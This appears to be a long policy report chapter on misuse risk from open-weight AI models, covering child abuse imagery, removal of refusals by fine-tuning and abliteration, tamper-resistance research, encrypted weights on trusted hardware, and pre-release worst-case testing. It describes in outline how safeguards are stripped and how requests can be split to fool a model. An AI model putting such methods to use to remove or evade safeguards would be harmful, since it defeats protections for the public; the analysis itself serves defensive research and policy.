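The best-documented harm from local models is child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to have it removed, reported that users of a single dark web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. The charity's analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. The people making the images could legally download the software and run it offline, where nobody could detect what they were doing. The problem has since spread to video. The foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025.

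In this case the marginal risk is clear. The main hosted image services block such requests, and no earlier tool let an unskilled person produce realistic images in unlimited numbers, including images of real children. The image is itself the harm, so the user needs no laboratory, accomplice or access to a victim's computer network.

These figures are less informative about the removal of safeguards. Some open image models had little protection in their weights to begin with, and people also fine-tuned models to produce material the models had been bad at producing. The counts don't separate images made in those ways from images made by removing a safeguard.

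Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not show how many of those tools were modified models, or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

The sceptics have a reasonable case on hacking. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an argument made on October 6, 2026 by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models. Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The argument has some force, because if the model had suddenly turned large numbers of amateurs into capable hackers, some of them would probably have been careless enough to get caught.

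A month is not long, though, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take weeks or months to notice a break-in. Even then, investigators usually find traces of the exploit, which may not reveal which model wrote it. Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted hacking comes from companies monitoring their own customers, as in Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign that used its model. No company monitors local models this way, so public reports will cover closed models more, even if criminals prefer local ones.

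By the end of October Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a month in which researchers disclosed one critical software flaw after another, including flaws in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code. People had begun to call the month "Black October", and Lambert treats it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also mentions a security incident at the exchange Binance, but cautions that the cryptocurrency industry has always suffered hacks.

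These events strengthen the case that AI in general has raised the risk. They are much weaker evidence of how much GLM-5.3 added to it, let alone how much removing the model's safeguards added. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get published, and a disclosure need not identify the model that helped.

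## The argument that technical protection alone is insufficient

Better safeguards would make open-weight models harder to misuse. A common argument is that even very good safeguards would not be enough unless people and institutions also acted. The argument has five premises.

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them.
2. On a private machine, nobody else can monitor, update or withdraw the model.
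3. Modified copies spread to people who could not have made them.
4. Some developers will release capable models with weak protection, because protection costs money and performance and users dislike refusals.
5. A model cannot see who is asking or why, so it cannot reliably tell a defender from an attacker.

The conclusion is that safeguards inside a model cannot by themselves prevent serious misuse. A safeguard that nobody could remove would address much of this argument, but weakly protected models from other developers would still exist, and people could still hide the purpose of their requests.

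### 1. Anyone who holds the weights can change them

The most direct defence would be to delete a dangerous ability after training, so that someone who removed the model's refusals would gain little. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this at the AI company Reflection on models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins such as the ability to program in Perl. A successful method had to remove the ability, survive tampering and leave related abilities intact, but none did all three. Editing a single layer removed about half of a model's ability to write working Perl without much damage to its other programming, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of what it had lost. Editing more layers rarely removed Perl cleanly.

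The premise depends on the cost of tampering, because "can change" covers everything from a few dollars to the price of a new model. If tampering cost more than any attacker could pay, it wouldn't matter that it was possible. Proud and Fram accept this and aim only to make recovery as expensive as possible, since anyone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch. The premise holds at present prices, because even data filtering has shown resistance to only $50 to $200 worth of fine-tuning.

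### 2. Nobody else controls a private machine

This is true of any local model by definition. How much harmful use happens on local models is open to dispute, since few individuals can run the largest ones at home.

That limit is weakening as small models improve. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed copies for local use. A criminal group can also buy or rent larger machines.

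Most misuse of a locally run model harms people only after its output leaves the user's machine. A filter may catch a fraudulent email when it reaches an inbox, and an attack on a company passes through that company's network. Running a model locally therefore removes one opportunity to stop the harm, though often the earliest one.

### 3. Modified copies spread

Thousands of modified models are already public, so nobody seriously disputes that they spread. But this premise is much stronger for models whose refusals have been removed than for models whose filtered knowledge has been restored, because few people would both restore that knowledge and share the result. The premise also matters less for the most capable attackers, who can modify a model themselves.

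### 4. Some developers will protect their models badly

The developer bears the burden of protecting a model, while most of the benefit goes to people who never use it. Some defences, including TAR, make the model noticeably less capable. Testing also takes time. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. Transformer reports that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but without such evaluations outsiders had to rely on that judgement.

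Developers also have a reason not to test too thoroughly for ways their models could be misused. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the marginal-risk test, explain why in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can train it to stop and avoid bad press. If it finds that criminals could build a hacking operation around the model, it may have no fix, and would then be releasing the model with knowledge of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that outsiders should lead this kind of testing.

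The evidence that users dislike refusals is mostly indirect. People download modified models in large numbers, and at least one start-up sells access to them, but neither fact shows how many customers a developer loses by being strict.

Some safeguards also require few resources, as O'Brien and colleagues found with data filtering. A careful developer gives up little by using them, and a hospital or bank may prefer its model, so there is good reason to expect protection to improve on average. But the premise holds even if only a few capable models are exceptions, and GLM-5.2, which has weak refusals on hacking, is already one.

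### 5. A model cannot see who is asking or why

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling a colleague that a project deadline has moved and that the new schedule is at a link. This could be ordinary office work or the start of a fraud, depending on the page behind the link, which the model never receives. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "phishing emails are just regular emails", so a model could refuse to write them only by refusing to write any emails.

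They find the same problem elsewhere. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology. Someone running a disinformation campaign can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading context afterwards. A student's homework question looks the same as anyone else's. In each case a stricter model would refuse more honest users and still help some dishonest ones.

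Hacking is now probably the most important example. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk there. The exploit results of 2026 have made that judgment out of date, but they also make the pair's point about context more serious. A company checking its own browser for flaws and a gang looking for a way to break in can send a model the same request.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, making an exception for child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever the user intends.

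A correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests a wider exception. They first listed intimate images made without consent alongside abuse material, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. Many developers nevertheless have their models refuse all nudity, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile. A model can therefore prevent a kind of misuse without detecting it, provided that honest users lose little when it refuses the whole category. They would lose too much if it refused all emails or all software debugging.

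A model working as an agent may also have much more information than a single request provides. Over two days inside a company's network, it could detect signs that its access is unauthorised. But the user can split the job into harmless-looking tasks or lie about its purpose, which often worked in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

A company that hosts a model has some of the missing context. It can review hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes the attack that followed, before deciding whether the customer is a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this far easier than building the judgement into the model, but noted that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring works.

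### Two thought experiments

Imagine that one developer releases a model with a perfect safeguard and another releases an equally capable model with none. Anyone who wants help with a crime uses the unprotected one. If h₁, h₂ and so on stand for the most help an attacker can get from each available model, after whatever tampering they can afford, then the help available to them is

$$H = \max(h_1, h_2, h_3, \ldots)$$

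Protecting one model lowers H only if that model was more capable than all the others, and then only to the level of the next best. So a perfect safeguard on the second-best model would do almost nothing to stop determined attackers. The same safeguard on the best model would keep its extra capability from them until an unprotected rival caught up.

Something similar happened in 2026, when a rival model, GLM-5.3, caught up with the closed model Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview kept that level of capability from attackers only temporarily, but it gave defenders several months with the better model, which could be very valuable if they used the time to repair software.

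If anyone could remove a model's refusals in a minute but no user ever bothered to, the safeguard would be nearly worthless by any measure of tamper resistance, yet it would work every time.

Real users fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for help with something harmful. When it refuses, 990 give up and ten find a modified copy. If all 1,000 would have done equal harm, this weak safeguard prevented 99% of the harm. If each of the ten would have done a thousand times as much harm as each of the others, it prevented only 9%.

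Refusals are useful against harms such as forged sick notes and impulsive threats, where many people each do a little damage and some give up when refused. They are a poor defence against a pandemic, which one persistent person might be enough to cause. Fewer people give up when modified copies of a model are easy to find, since downloading one takes hardly more effort than downloading the original.

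### Weights that only trusted hardware can read

The main technical way to stop this escalation is to give people a model that they can run but can't read or change. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to do this. The developer can encrypt the weights so that only a protected area of an approved processor can decrypt them. The developer can also tie a model to one particular chip, using the chip's unique fingerprint. Or a manufacturer can build the weights permanently into the silicon.

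Companies can already use the encrypted version. In the design that NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes, it works roughly as follows.

1. The model's developer encrypts the weights and sets the conditions under which a machine may receive the key.
2. The customer's machine starts a sealed-off virtual computer and produces signed evidence of what is running inside it. This is called attestation.
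3. A key service compares the evidence with the developer's conditions and releases the key only if they match.
4. The virtual computer decrypts the weights and runs the model. The customer can't read the weights, and the developer can't read the customer's data.

NVIDIA reports that a model can run this way at up to 98% of its normal speed. If the seal holds, nobody can fine-tune or abliterate the model without the developer's agreement. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) recommends models that people can use but not easily modify, but points out that jailbreaks would still work.

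*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of this technology, explains that the design trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. That trust is reasonable when the host is a large cloud company, but the host of a local model is the user, the person the safeguard is supposed to stop. NVIDIA's design also isn't meant to protect against physical attacks.

Researchers demonstrated two practical attacks of this kind in 2025. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing a main cause that they share would require changing the processor itself. *TEE Anchor* adds that machines in guarded data centres are safer because attackers can't easily reach them. But an attacker would need to succeed on only one private machine to be able to publish the decrypted weights.

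Methods that don't rely on special hardware have done worse. With TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme from 2024, developers release part of the weights in a mathematically disguised form. The model gives the same answers but runs up to eight times more slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues recovered the original weights from the disguised form in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025). They also set out formal tests for future schemes, and noted that preventing recovery of the exact weights is a weak guarantee because some practical attacks don't need them.

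Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, wanted every use of a downloaded model to require the owner's permission. A simple permission check in front of the model would fail because anyone with the files could delete the check. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, would protect the model strongly but make it roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times slower to run.

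Cheng and colleagues also proved that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted uses, because the answers themselves teach the attacker how to imitate the model. Under simplifying assumptions, an owner who wants to prevent this must keep the number of permitted answers, N, below

$$N < c\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

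where d measures the complexity of the family of models being imitated, ε is the error that the imitator will accept, δ is the allowed chance that the imitation fails, and c is a constant. For a model with billions of weights this limit could be enormous, so it isn't much use for setting a quota. It does show that secrecy of the weights can't protect a model completely if people use it enough.

The version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready to use detects unauthorised use but does not prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret replies to secret questions, then puts those questions to public services to see which ones are running it. If a service fails to report a share α of its use, n independent questions will detect this with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With 10% unreported and 50 questions, the probability is about 99.5%. The method can't detect use on a private machine,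 because the model's owner can't send questions to it.

### Whether a locked model is still open

An encrypted model on a customer's own machine is local, but it isn't open-weight in the usual sense. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, along with what people need to run it on any input and see the full range of probabilities it assigns. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for models, calls the models it protects "closed-weight". NVIDIA likewise presents its design as a way to deliver proprietary and frontier models.

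| | Open weights | Encrypted weights on the customer's machine | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stays with the user | Yes | Yes, if the application is set up that way | No |
| Outsiders can study the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Users can fine-tune freely | Yes | No | Only as the company allows |
| Developer can cut off access | No | Yes, by withholding keys | Yes |

Encryption therefore preserves the privacy a law firm wants but gives up most of what researchers and small language communities want. It also makes users depend on the developer again. If Anthropic had supplied Fable 5 in this form, the US order of June 2026 could have required it to stop issuing keys, and customers would have lost the model once their machines needed new keys. Encryption might be a sensible compromise for a very dangerous model, and is certainly more useful than no access at all. But an encrypted model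 is a new kind of closed model, so encryption does not solve the problem of protecting open ones.

Another proposal, *What if we enforced AI model safety at the level of GPUs*, would leave the weights readable but have the chips that run most AI models load only models with a valid certificate, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, so the essay suggests checking that it is the developer's unaltered original. This would also block harmless fine-tuning, though the rule could be limited to the most powerful models. The scheme would also require NVIDIA to restrict what its customers can do with its products.

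Gomes proposes that new chips keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority. Machines without an internet connection could use licences that expire. Existing chips would go on working for years without these features, and Gomes thinks the main obstacle is getting manufacturers to adopt the plan. The plan is also poorly matched to safeguard removal, because the records would cover only training runs above a certain size and, as Gomes says earlier in the paper, removing a safeguard takes negligible computing power.

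### What does not follow

Safeguards still stop people who give up easily, and on the most capable model they can delay more persistent people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that training models to refuse serves a purpose. They argue only that most defences against misuse must be elsewhere, such as in email filters that catch phishing whether or not AI wrote it.

The argument also does not show that governments should ban open release. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, proposes that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Blocking one of the two equally capable models would fail the second condition, because attackers would still have the other. Buytaert wrote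 in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model dangerous enough to meet the first condition, but that he expected one eventually.

Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may push people towards channels that nobody oversees. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting open models would increase misuse, since a rule that some people evade can still reduce misuse overall.

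Closed models are not safe by default either. They too receive requests that don't reveal what the user will do with the answer, and some can lose their refusals through the company's own services. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. But a company that runs a closed model has a chance to notice misuse and respond.

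### Whether refusal could become inseparable from ability

Some researchers think that safeguards fail because developers add them as a thin layer, and that better engineering could tie refusal so closely to a model's abilities that removing refusal would ruin those abilities. If they are right, having the weights would no longer be enough to get a capable model that doesn't refuse.

The best evidence so far comes from a team at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Abliteration depends on finding a difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that this difference is hard to find. They measure it as

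$$d = \frac{(\text{mean}_H - \text{mean}_B)^2}{\text{var}_H + \text{var}_B}$$

where H stands for harmful requests, B for benign ones, and the means and variances describe the activity along the line on which the two averages differ. A large d means that the two groups are easy to tell apart. At each step, the training procedure picks the requests that are currently easiest to separate and adjusts the model to bring them closer together. Other parts of the training keep it refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

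Brugere and colleagues tested the result on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the average harm score across five attacks fell from about 0.50 to 0.08. The most successful attack reached 0.17, compared with 0.85 on the undefended model. The model's general knowledge hardly changed. Some other defences had even lower harm scores on particular models, but only because they had damaged those models. One made a small Llama model refuse 86% of harmless requests.

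This is an advance against abliteration, and there may be simpler ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that refusals are easier to disable when the training examples all begin in similar ways, which suggests that developers could gain some protection just by varying the wording.

However, Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defended model, or fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Most of their attacks also used requests that overlapped heavily with those used to train the defence. Hiding the refusal mechanism does not make the model's abilities depend on it.

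Proud and Fram show why the missing fine-tuning test matters. They trained three models with a different defence against abliteration, and these models still refused at least 89% of the time after abliteration, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. When Proud and Fram fine-tuned both sets instead, all the models had lost most of their refusals by the first check, after eight steps. They suggest building refusal into the computations a model needs for its tasks, so that removing it would damage the model, but they leave this to future work.

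## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

A developer can't take back published weights, so release is the last decision it fully controls. Before release, it can still retrain the model, limit access to certain customers or decide never to release it. When deciding, it should assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards.

### Testing the model an attacker will have

Developers of open-weight models have mostly estimated a model's danger by reporting how often it refuses unsafe requests. That rate describes the model as released, but a serious attacker will use a version with the safeguards removed. In a worst-case test, the developer removes the safeguards itself, measures what the altered model can do, and uses the result to decide whether and how to release the weights.

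The quantity the developer wants to know is

$$K(B) = \max_{a\,:\,\text{cost}(a)\,\le\,B}\ \text{ability}\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

where θ is the weights the developer plans to release, a is any way of altering them, and B is the most an attacker could spend. The developer sets a limit M in advance and releases the weights only if K(B) is below it.

Nobody can try every possible alteration, so the test gives a lower bound on K(B). If any altered version exceeds M, the developer knows that K(B) does too. If every version it tries stays below M, an attacker might still find one that exceeds it, so a careful developer would want the results to be well below M.

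OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. One set of questions asked for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored zero as released because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, but left it out because the model was not close to the level of concern.

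They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. This is a demanding standard. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips, or about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. An attacker at the top of the assumed budget range could have paid for that, and would have lacked only the expertise to train an equivalent model from scratch.

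The limit came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than they could already get in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get from it by jailbreaking. They also compared gpt-oss in biology with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

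| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological weapons | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
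| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Removing the refusals made a large difference in biology but none in hacking, where the original model had never refused a test task. Extra training in hacking helped very little. The altered model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

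OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model did not reach the company's High capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then published the weights.

Some of the test's weaknesses would make gpt-oss look safer than it was. Wallace and colleagues used little training data and simple tools, and they did not try putting back the documents on hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. But they also did not try to enhance the rival open-weight models in the same way, so those models probably scored below what an attacker could get them to do, which exaggerated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

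### What the outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR counted eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones fully implemented.

The sixth asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

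This gap affects the main conclusion, because the comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was below High. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the classification may have depended heavily on that one test. An early version of ProtocolQA had also overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and retest every model. Outsiders have no way to check o3's classification, though none of this means it was wrong.

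METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request and says its conclusions did not change. Its brief covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The brief also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. The start-up might intend no harm, but anyone could then use the improved model for free.

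### Whether other developers publish such tests

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, proposed in July 2026 that anyone releasing the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He added that he knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release.

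Taken literally, this was wrong, because OpenAI had published one almost a year earlier. It had removed its own model's refusals, reported that almost none were left, and measured what the model could then do.

But Hadley was mainly asking how well safeguards resist removal, which OpenAI's paper barely addresses. It assumes safeguards can be removed and does not compare removal methods or report the cheapest one that works. He and OpenAI therefore don't conflict on that narrower point.

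OpenAI's test is more useful for a model protected only by refusal training, because removing that protection costs so little that measuring the exact cost would rarely change the decision. Hadley's is more useful when a developer claims that its safeguards last, as one might after filtering its training data. More companies could also run Hadley's test. He thinks a competent team could do it in a few weeks, whereas OpenAI used its most effective internal training techniques. A developer with weaker techniques could run OpenAI's kind of test, get a lower score and conclude that an equally dangerous model was safer.

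Hadley's complaint is fair for most of the industry, though gpt-oss is a rare exception. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Developers may do safety work without documenting it.

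*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found similar gaps. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, which doesn't commit the company to publishing one. The French developer Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users type, without further testing of what its models could do.

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes published their joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Outsiders therefore had some evidence before the weights were public, but only about the hosted version with its safeguards in place.

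### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to publish them in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. A small group of launch partners would get access first. The most sensitive hacking functions would be available only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme.

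Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. He took it as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia AI later published its risk framework jointly with Z.ai, so he has a stake in the matter. Still, the delay goes beyond what most open-weight developers have reported doing.

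According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, anyone could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid services even under these restrictions, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the main model were still due. Until their release, the public could not alter the main model, and Z.ai could screen requests and monitor what the model was doing.

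Once the weights came out in late August, the trusted access programme could control only what Z.ai itself hosted. Axios reported that the company had acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the public weights. Those weights seem to include most of the sensitive functions, since the released model refused none of the attack scenarios that Irregular later gave it.

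A delay can still be useful, partly because it gives the developer time to run tests that might change its mind. This works only if the developer is willing to cancel the release, and Z.ai had announced an approximate date before the assessments were finished. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports many ability scores but no test of the safeguards or of their removal, so readers can't tell from it how close the company came to a different decision.

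A delay also gives defenders a head start. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source maintainers should also have advanced tools, and it offered to scan selected projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai had documented 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects by the time of the announcement. Fixing them all within two weeks would have meant fixing about 174 a day. Maintainers had presumably fixed some already, but users aren't protected until they install each fix.

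A delay won't make the weights less dangerous on the day they come out unless the developer uses the time to change the model. Z.ai said it was strengthening safeguards, but Anthropic later got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 with simple techniques.

The licence adds one permanent restriction. As Blanco explains, a company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before using it commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Smaller hosts and people running their own copies don't need a review, and the Flash version has a standard licence without this condition. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

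### Tiers and stages

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue for tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk and demonstrated safety. A developer might publish one model's weights, offer a riskier model only to vetted researchers, and keep a third private. They want rules to follow risk rather than treat all "open models" alike, since even among the ten most downloaded text models, some were about 400 times larger than others. Under their approach, a developer should open a model only after providing credible evidence that its risks can be managed.

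In a staged release, a developer gives people increasing access to the same model over time and can stop or turn back at any stage before the last. Casper and colleagues describe intermediate steps, including beta tests, access for selected users and fine-tuning on the developer's own servers.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Use the model under an agreement | Retrain it or cancel the release |
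| Hosted access | Send it requests | Monitor, filter and suspend accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt it without receiving the weights | Examine the training data and the altered versions |
| Split deployment | Run part of the model themselves | Stop running the other part |
| Open weights | Anything their hardware allows | Publish a new version |

Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative stage before a developer releases the weights, because it shows how people alter the model while the developer can still respond. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would usually leave this fine-tuning unrestricted to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their training data.

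Patient attackers would also have little reason to take part in a staged release, because someone who expects the weights in two weeks can wait and do the same work unobserved. Staged release is therefore likely to reveal careless customers, accidental damage to safeguards and unforeseen uses, but it will miss these attackers. A developer can reduce this problem by not committing to a release date, or to publishing the weights at all.

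Split deployment slows the model down because the user's machine and the server have to communicate for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part of the model. Research on small models suggests that this is easy when the hidden part is small, but Casper and colleagues say that how hard it would be for large models is not well understood.

### What should stop a release

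OpenAI's definition of High capability is a reasonable starting point for biology, because it depends on whom the model helps. If an altered model would let a novice make a known biological threat that they couldn't have made otherwise, it is hard to think of a commercial benefit that would justify publishing the weights.

How much a model helps novices is a poor measure of its hacking risk. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from skilled groups that use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release even if it taught beginners nothing. A suitable test would measure how much more an experienced team could do in a week with the model, though this is harder than scoring the model on a set of puzzles.

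Developers disagree about how capable a model can be before its weights are too dangerous to publish. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks. Mythos 5 was much better at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 78.0% against 54.4%, so the two models were not equally dangerous. But neither company has identified a score between those two at which publishing the weights would become unacceptable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's announcement three days later by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, but it had also published a worst-case test of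 its own open model.

The developer should set the limit before seeing the results. Otherwise a company that has spent heavily on a model can easily find a reason to raise it. METR would prefer developers to publish their limits and keep them the same from one model to the next. New tests will sometimes make that impractical, so as a compromise it suggests that developers show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before using them.

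GLM-5.3 also shows how much a worst-case test can miss. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got all the improvement from later training. The score for building exploits rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, which the company says was faster than it expected. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the starting point for a much better hacking model, although building it would have taken something like Z.ai's expertise and computing power, which not every attacker has. A test of GLM-5.2 that only removed its refusals would have badly underestimated how capable the model could become with more training.

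### How the baseline drifts

Developers can also judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond existing open-weight models. OpenAI gave this added risk more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it would have no good way to intervene once the weights were public. This reasoning makes sense for a single release decision.

The trouble comes when every developer applies the rule in turn. Suppose each may release a model that is at most δ points more capable than the best open-weight model so far. If the best one starts at C₀, then after n releases the best model can be as high as

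$$C_n = C_0 + n\,\delta$$

which has no upper limit. Start from GLM-5.2's 24.4% on the exploit test and allow ten points at a time. Six releases could take open-weight models to 84.4%, beyond Mythos 5, without anyone breaking the rule. Kimi K3 would have passed in July, as it scored 32.2%. GLM-5.3 would have failed in August because it was 22 points higher still, but it would have passed if two other developers had released models at 40% and 48% in the meantime.

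New releases can change the baseline during a test. SecureBio's analysis left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison, because they came out too late.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk, so that a series of releases doesn't reach High or beyond without any single release making a clear jump. In practice this means setting a ceiling M that stays fixed however capable other open models become. Developers could also measure each new model against a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of a particular year, so that the record shows the total increase across many small steps.

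The choice of baseline matters for safeguards too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which had weak safeguards against use for hacking, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. A developer that compared its new model with GLM-5.2 only as released could match those weak safeguards and say that it had made nothing worse. Comparing altered versions of both models avoids this problem.

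Once one developer has released a model above a fixed ceiling, the ceiling still requires everyone else to hold back models that may add very little risk. This situation is quite likely because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. The cautious company would lose customers while attackers used its rival's model.

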